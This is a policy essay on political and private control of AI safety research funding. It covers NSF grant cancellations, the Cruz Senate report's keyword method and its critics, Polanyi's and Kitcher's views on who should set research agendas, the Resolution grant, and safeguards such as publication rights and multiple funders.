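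The study cannot establish that the research itself stayed the same. In 49 of 70 cases, reviewers found that the new summary also described the project's aims differently, and a team that rewrites its aims may go on to change its experiments. Two of the three reviewers had helped write the study, and all three knew its purpose.

Rewording did not protect every subject. Grants that named sexual and gender minorities were cancelled 37.8 percentage points more often than others, after Xie and colleagues controlled for flagged words and grant type. Officials apparently objected to the subject of these grants and to the vocabulary of the others. In AI safety, a fairness project with "equity" in its abstract may have survived if its researchers deleted the word. Misinformation research was probably at greater risk because NSF named that subject explicitly.

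The order to say "Super Intelligence" could also distort such counts. If the new term spreads to grant abstracts, a search for "AI safety" will find fewer grants from late 2026, even if NSF funds the same research. Analysts will then have to search for both terms or, better, classify projects by what they do.

### How far money moves researchers

Studies of other fields agree that political pressure on funding changes scientists' behaviour, but they measure different changes. In 2003, members of Congress challenged NIH grants for research on sexuality and HIV. Kempner (2008), cited by Xie and colleagues, found that no grant was cancelled but investigators removed words that critics might search for. The China Initiative, a US government campaign, made it harder to get funding for joint projects between American and Chinese researchers. Aghion and co-authors, whose research is summarised by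 Rohner and colleagues, found that it damaged these collaborations and the careers of Chinese scholars.

None of these studies estimates how much funding it would take to get researchers to change topic, such as whether an extra £100,000 would persuade a specialist in fairness to study deception instead. The answer probably depends on how much the new work resembles the old. Someone who already runs experiments on language models could switch within months, but a sociologist who interviews people rejected by automated hiring systems would need new skills or a new collaborator. To measure the effect of funding, a researcher could use scores held by UK AISI to identify applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed an Alignment Project grant, then compare what the two groups were publishing three years later.

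### Whether other funders can take over

Private donors have enough money to replace many lost public grants in AI safety. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 grantmakers in the field together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. The public programmes are much smaller. Hazell's figure is an insider's estimate from an article meant to attract recruits, and it probably includes advocacy and training as well as research.

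| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million | First 11 awards |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | First round, including money from companies and charities |
| CIFAR's programme in Canada | C$27 million | Research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| CAISI | $10 million a year | The centre's whole budget |
| AI safety philanthropy | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | All grants, by Hazell's estimate |
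| AI companies' own safety research | No comparable figure | Staff, computing and outside grants |

The table understates public spending, because general programmes also pay for safety research. NSF puts more than $700 million a year into AI, and nobody has published the share that goes to safety. Even 5% would be $35 million a year. Data are also missing on how many safety researchers the companies employ and how much computing time those researchers use, which may well cost more than their salaries.

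Public and private money are also hard to separate. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, nearly half the value of the programme's first awards. If the government closes a joint programme like this, the donor can fund the same researchers directly, but the researchers lose NSF's reviewers and the standing that a federal grant gives a young academic.

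Replacing two dozen of the cancelled misinformation grants would have cost only about $13 million, since the average NSF grant cancelled by August 2025 had about $550,000 unspent. But Open Philanthropy made its grant to NSF as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A project on deceptive models fits that description well, while a study of why people believe false posts, or of whether a benefits system treats disabled people unfairly, fits it poorly. Researchers proposing such a study would have to persuade other charities.

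There is little sign that other funders made up for lost federal funding in science generally. About a quarter of the scientists in the SciOPS survey said that their funding from state and local governments or from their own universities had also fallen. Only 9% reported an increase in university money, and few had managed to raise more from non-federal sources. Safety researchers may have done better, because philanthropic spending in their field is growing fast. The acknowledgements in their papers would show whether they found other funding, since most journals ask authors to name their funders. A researcher who lost an NSF grant in April 2025 has probably published something since.

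## Arguments for and against political direction of safety research

Political conditions seem to change what some researchers study and how they describe it, but that alone does not make the conditions wrong. A government that pays for safety research has some right to steer it. The dispute is over how far that right extends, including whether the government may influence researchers' conclusions as well as their choice of questions.

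### Taxpayers and elected governments

The argument for political direction rests on accountability to taxpayers. In its August 2025 order on grants, the White House wrote that the government "holds tax revenue in trust for the American people". In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Stops Wasteful Grantmaking*, it blamed "unelected, unaccountable bureaucrats" for frivolous awards. On this view, the president's appointees should have the last word on grants because voters can remove a president but not an NSF programme officer.

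The argument that winning an election entitles politicians to direct research works well for budgets and broad priorities, and less well for single grants. If a party campaigns on defending the country against engineered viruses and wins, it can reasonably move money towards research on AI and biological weapons. But people who chose a president because of food prices have expressed no opinion on whether to keep funding a professor's tests of a hiring model.

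Congress is also elected, and it decides what the money is for, so an appointee who cancels research it funded is overriding elected officials on behalf of the president. In a July 2026 letter described by Greenberg Traurig, Senate Democrats objected that OMB's proposed rule would undermine Congress's power over spending by letting agencies end awards so freely. Voters also need to know the priorities to judge them, and a comment letter published by the California Attorney General (2026) complained that the rule would hold recipients to "undefined political priorities".

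### Polanyi and Kitcher on who should choose

Supporters of political direction also point out that somebody has to choose the topics. Money granted for research on deceptive models cannot also fund research on unfair ones, and a panel of scientists that makes this choice is spending public money just as a minister would be.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that scientists should choose what to research. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If they work in sight of one another, each can add a piece as soon as someone else's move makes it possible, but if they all wait for orders from one supervisor, the group can go no faster than the supervisor can think. Polanyi concluded that public money should follow the judgement of the scientific community, and warned politicians: "You can kill or mutilate the advance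 of science, you cannot shape it." He recalled that on a BBC programme in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a practical use for the theory of relativity.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the public a much larger role in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He argued that the importance of a research question always depends on what people need or are curious about, so scientists have no special authority over the agenda. In his ideal, "well-ordered science", people who represent the range of views in society first learn from experts what research could achieve. They then listen to one another's needs, revise their own preferences and agree on priorities. Kitcher distinguished this from putting research to a simple vote, which he rejected as "vulgar democracy".

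Kitcher is more convincing about which harms safety researchers should study. No experiment can establish whether a small chance of losing control of AI matters more than widespread unfairness in hiring, so computer scientists have no more right than anyone else to decide. Polanyi is more convincing about methods. A minister can ask for ways to detect deception, but is unlikely to know whether they will come from interpretability, game theory or a project that nobody has yet connected with the problem.

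Neither Polanyi nor Kitcher offers much support for having political appointees approve individual grants. Polanyi accepted that scientists might turn to public tasks in an emergency, and some people think AI is such an emergency, but he expected scientists to do so willingly. Kitcher criticised arrangements in which scientists and a few privileged outsiders set the agenda, and a political appointee is such an outsider. A defender of the White House could answer that nobody has built Kitcher's ideal and that an election is the closest available substitute. That is a fair reply, but it is a better argument for a government publishing its priorities and defending them than for one applying them privately to each grant.

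### Agencies and researchers with their own aims

The main practical argument for a binding term is that it would stop programme staff from working around a published priority they don't share. For example, a minister might ask for research on cyberattacks, but staff who care more about discrimination might fund a fairness project as "security for vulnerable users".

There is evidence that agencies have had such aims. The computer scientist Leif Rasmussen searched the abstracts of NSF grants for seven words, including "equity", "diversity" and "gender". At least one appeared in 30.4% of 2020 grants, up from 2.9% in 1990 (Marginal Revolution's *Increased politicization and homogeneity in NSF grants*, 2021). Rasmussen suggested that the expected wording might be filtering out conservative applicants, who are less willing to use it (Washington Examiner's *Government science grants increasingly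 promote ‘woke’ ideas, study finds*). The rise continued under presidents of both parties, including Trump in his first term, so one government's programme cannot fully explain it.

AI safety programmes have faced the same charge, and it is partly true. NIST's consortium, for example, began as part of President Biden's programme.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) goes much further. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, describes AI safety experts as a partisan class, some of whom previously worked against disinformation. Its evidence is mainly people's past jobs, opinions and funders. For example, it notes that the head of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has advocated open borders. That is poor evidence about METR's tests, because a tester's views on immigration don't affect whether a model completes a hacking task.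 The foundation's stronger point is that some investors in AI companies also financially support the organisations that assess those companies, which would be a conflict of interest whatever the investors' politics.

Even if the whole charge were true, it would not clearly justify binding political terms. If one administration was wrong to make scientists promote its values, the obvious remedy is to stop agencies from doing this. Terms that favour the next administration's values repeat the fault and give appointees more power to pursue their own aims.

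### The Senate report on NSF grants

OMB's claim that 27% of new NSF grants in 2024 promoted diversity or far-left views comes from Senator Ted Cruz's report, which Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee wrote. The August 2025 order also relied on the report. The staff compiled their list of grants, worth a total of $2.05 billion, by narrowing a larger set in stages.

| Stage | Grants left |
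|---|---|
| All NSF grants awarded from 20 January 2021 to 4 April 2024 | 32,198 |
| Keep descriptions that contain a keyword | 29,099 |
| Remove those with only one keyword | 25,981 |
| Keep those that a spreadsheet formula classed as DEI | 12,295 |
| Again remove those with only one keyword | 6,580 |
| Remove those that used words such as "black" in another sense | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 individually and remove 31 | 3,483 |

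Nine in ten NSF grants matched the keyword search, because the 699 terms included "status", "institutional", "barrier" and "biased". "Biased" is an ordinary technical word in statistics and machine learning. The selection of grants therefore depended on the later stages, and the staff published neither the spreadsheet formula nor their test for "true scientific purpose".

Hicks (2025), in *Weaponized metascience*, thought the figures revealed a mistake. Removing grants with a single keyword a second time should have had no effect, yet the second pass removed 5,715 grants. This criticism is probably too harsh. The formula applied between the two passes changed which phrases counted, so a grant with three matches before might have had only one afterwards. Nobody outside the committee can check this without the formula.

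The clearest test of the committee's list came from the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* reviewed 100 of the grants at random and judged 40 to be "woke", 20 borderline and 40 not woke at all. One person made these judgements, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but the list's errors were often obvious. One listed project studied how attackers could exploit small devices that run without batteries, and was apparently included because its last sentence promised outreach to women in computer science. ProPublica found a project on sensors for infectious diseases whose abstract used "POC" to mean "point of care", which the list treated as "people of color".

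If the blogger's rate holds for the whole list, about 1,400 grants deserved the label, or roughly 4% of all the awards the staff examined. About half of the sampled grants that deserved it were programmes to attract students to science. This gives some support to Cruz's complaint, and the blogger agreed that NSF had funded some very poor projects of this kind, but the share is far below a quarter of NSF's work.

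Many scientists added a sentence about women or minorities to their proposals because the law encouraged it. Under a 2010 statute, NSF must consider the "broader impacts" of every proposal, and one of the seven goals Congress listed is to expand the participation of women and underrepresented groups. According to the House Science Committee Democrats, most of the grants on the list were there because of these passages, not the research. The Senate report never mentions the requirement, though at least part of what it presents as NSF's own agenda came from Congress.

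The Democrats' rebuttal is also partisan, and it contains a mistake. The Democrats estimated that more than 70 other grants did not belong on the list, because the Senate staff had removed about 2% of the grants they read. But the staff had left only about 2,050 grants unread, so the same rate gives roughly 44. The blogger's sample suggests that both figures are far too low.

The staff reported a rise from 0.29% of new awards in 2021 to 27% in 2024, which is hard to believe. DeepAudit, a research group where Rasmussen works, later found DEI terms in 34% of NSF grants in 2022, only slightly above his figure for 2020 (Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*). A stricter search would find fewer grants in every year, but it should not turn a gradual increase into a ninetyfold one. The cause may be the federal spending database that the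 staff searched, for example if the descriptions filed there in 2021 were much shorter. The 2024 figure also covers only about three months. Some readers then exaggerated it. For example, Why Evolution Is True's *DEI “studies” displace scientific research at the National Science Foundation* (2024) took 27% of new grants to mean 27% of NSF's funding.

The report also does not show that NSF passed over better science. Showing this would require the reviewers' scores for winning and losing proposals, but the staff had only short public descriptions. Hicks added that the descriptions did not reveal whom the universities had hired, so they could not support the claim that NSF chose researchers by ethnicity or politics.

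These mistakes mattered because NSF was using similar keywords in early 2025. The Cruz list covered about 11% of the grants the Senate staff had started with, but 45% of those that NSF ended between 18 and 25 April, according to *NSF Grant Terminations Under the Trump Administration* (2025).

### Why safety research needs independence

The argument for independence is that a safety test is worth paying for only if people can trust its results, and political pressure to hide failures makes the passes unreliable too. Suppose half of all new models have a dangerous flaw, and a certain test always finds it. Anyone can then trust a model that passes. But if political pressure leads the testers to report half of the failures as passes, then 50 sound models and 25 flawed ones pass out of every 100, so a third of the passes are false.

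This also harms the government, which uses AI systems and needs to know which ones work. A president who holds tax revenue "in trust" should therefore want researchers who can contradict the president. This is the best reply to the argument from democracy because one can make it while accepting that the public is entitled to value for its money.

Supporters of political direction can answer that researchers have reasons to bias their results even without political interference. A team that reports an alarming flaw may attract more attention and grants than one that finds nothing. Other scientists can reduce this danger by repeating the test, but only if the first team has published its methods. Political conditions do not reduce it.

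Conditions can make it risky for researchers to publish an unwelcome report, even if the funder never forbids it. A researcher told Undark (2025) that just being on Cruz's list "is scary". Accountability always imposes some burden, and many scientists dislike audits as well. But unlike a reputation clause such as DSIT's, an audit imposes the same burden on a team whatever the team finds.

Terms that change with each government also disrupt long projects. In *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026), a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson says that OMB's proposed rule would have stifled that work. European governments approved the collider in 1994, and physicists announced the discovery in 2012, a period that spanned three American presidencies. Few AI safety experiments last nearly that long, and a plan written five years ago would be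 useless for testing today's models. The argument is therefore weaker for experiments on particular systems than for mathematical work on alignment, studies that follow the same people over several years, and doctoral students, who may need five years of support.

Some critics overstate how new the problem is. In *Executive Order Targets Federal Grantmaking, Expands Political Oversight and Termination Authority* (AERA, 2025), the head of the American Educational Research Association called the August 2025 order an "unprecedented attack on scientific peer review". Congress had already intervened on a smaller scale in 2013, when it limited NSF's political science grants to projects that the agency's director certified as promoting national security or American economic interests. In response, NSF cancelled grant requests in the field for the rest of the year.

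### Choosing topics without controlling findings

A government could accept the case for independence but reply that it wants to choose only the topics. In some programmes, this leaves researchers free to reach their own conclusions. AI Forge, the defence-led programme for university research, takes its topics from a White House plan, but a team it funds could still conclude that no known method reliably controls AI agents.

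The separation between choosing topics and controlling findings fails when officials already know roughly what the research will find. Suppose ten studies have shown that hiring models disadvantage older applicants. A minister who refuses to fund an eleventh, on newer models, can keep an embarrassing result from the public almost as well as a censor could. Officials can do the same by limiting a topic to some companies' models.

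Kitcher considered research likely to harm people who are already disadvantaged, such as studies of race and intelligence. He thought that scientists might have a moral duty not to do it, but he opposed an official ban, partly because many people would conclude that the state was hiding an uncomfortable truth. A left-wing government would face the same suspicion if it banned research on chatbots' bias against conservatives, as would a right-wing government that banned research on chatbots' bias against women.

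Governments could choose research topics while mostly avoiding influence over the findings if they chose topics before researchers had results, worded each topic as an open question and included every company's models. For example, a government could fund research on whether hiring models treat applicants differently by age, rather than research meant to show that the models are fair. Researchers would still need another source of money to study questions that a government never wants to ask.

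### Private money and the Resolution grant

The largest recent example of private funding is a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to Resolution, a new alignment research institute formerly called Sequent. The grant is about fifteen times the total of the first 11 awards in NSF's main safety programme. Resolution reported that it took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

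The grant has a base of $108 million. The other $52 million, almost a third of the total, depends on "hiring success and compute needs". Neither condition refers to a topic, a viewpoint or a result. They could still influence the institute, because they give it a reason to recruit quickly and to prefer projects that need many processors. But a funder has good reason not to pay in advance for researchers who may never join.

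Resolution says it will either make progress towards reliable alignment or look for evidence of why alignment is hard. The freedom to do either is useful, but it may not be a severe test of whether its funder, Coefficient Giving, would tolerate unwelcome findings. Coefficient Giving supports this work because it takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, so evidence that alignment is hard would fit its views fairly well. A finding that the danger was greatly exaggerated would be a better test.

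The announcement also does not give the contract terms, including whether Coefficient Giving can end the grant early, change its scope or review papers before publication, so even the $108 million should not be called unconditional. Outsiders know less about the terms of this grant than about those of the Alignment Project, for which the British government has published a sample agreement.

Private donors face fewer legal limits than governments, which has advantages and drawbacks. The First Amendment does not stop an American foundation from choosing grant holders for their opinions, and nobody can use freedom of information law to see its files. If a foundation drops a researcher over an unwelcome paper, the researcher usually has no legal claim unless the contract provides one. In Kitcher's terms, a wealthy donor is as much a privileged outsider as a political appointee.

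Private money therefore protects researchers mainly from changes of government, and may not protect them from the AI industry. Resolution expects much more philanthropy to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors might hesitate to fund research that would lower the value of the company behind their wealth.

### Remedies and the problems they solve

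Publishing agreements in full is the easiest reform. It would reveal hidden terms, such as those in CAISI's testing agreements with AI companies, and let researchers compare funders before they apply. Officials could still redact classified thresholds and companies' trade secrets. But publication would not remove a bad clause or reveal a phone call in which an official suggests dropping an experiment.

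Fixed terms would protect projects already under way. A funder would promise not to change a grant's subject or end it for, say, three years, except in cases of misconduct, serious lack of progress or a cut in the funder's own budget. The federal rules of 2013 came close to this. The democratic objection is that a new government would have to pay for its predecessor's choices, though it would not have to do so for long. If three-year grants start at an even rate, a third of the money becomes available each year, so a government with a four-year term could redirect all of it by the end of its third year.

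Independent selection panels guard against officials rejecting proposals because of their authors' views. Britain's Haldane principle already favours independent selection for the research councils, but not for a ministry's own grants. A panel cannot help if officials never invite proposals on the subject, and its members may share a political outlook, as Rasmussen's critique of NSF implies. Funders could partly address this shared outlook by appointing members with different views and drawing lots among proposals of similar quality. Ministers who overrule a panel should have to publish their reasons.

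A guaranteed right to publish does the most to protect findings, and a government that grants it gives up little that it could openly defend wanting. The right needs an exception for dangerous details, such as working instructions for a pathogen. To stop officials from stretching the exception, the contract could give them 60 days to object in writing, limit objections to specific passages and send disputes to an outside expert. The contract should also rule out penalties for reputational harm caused by honest results. Otherwise, DSIT could let a paper be published and still treat it as a default under its sample agreement.

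Even a team with this right may stay silent if it needs the same funder to renew its grant next year. Having several funders for one project reduces that dependence. If three funders each pay a third, a team that offends one of them can keep most of its staff while it looks for a replacement. The arrangement fails if one funder can veto money from the others, as DSIT can under its sample agreement, or if one supplies a supercomputer that the rest cannot replace. It also works poorly if the funders share the same interests, so three AI companies would give less protection than one company, a charity and a research council. Each funder may impose its own forms, reviews and restrictions, and a small team could spend much of its time satisfying them. A single contract, with one set of reports and no veto for any funder, would avoid most of that burden.
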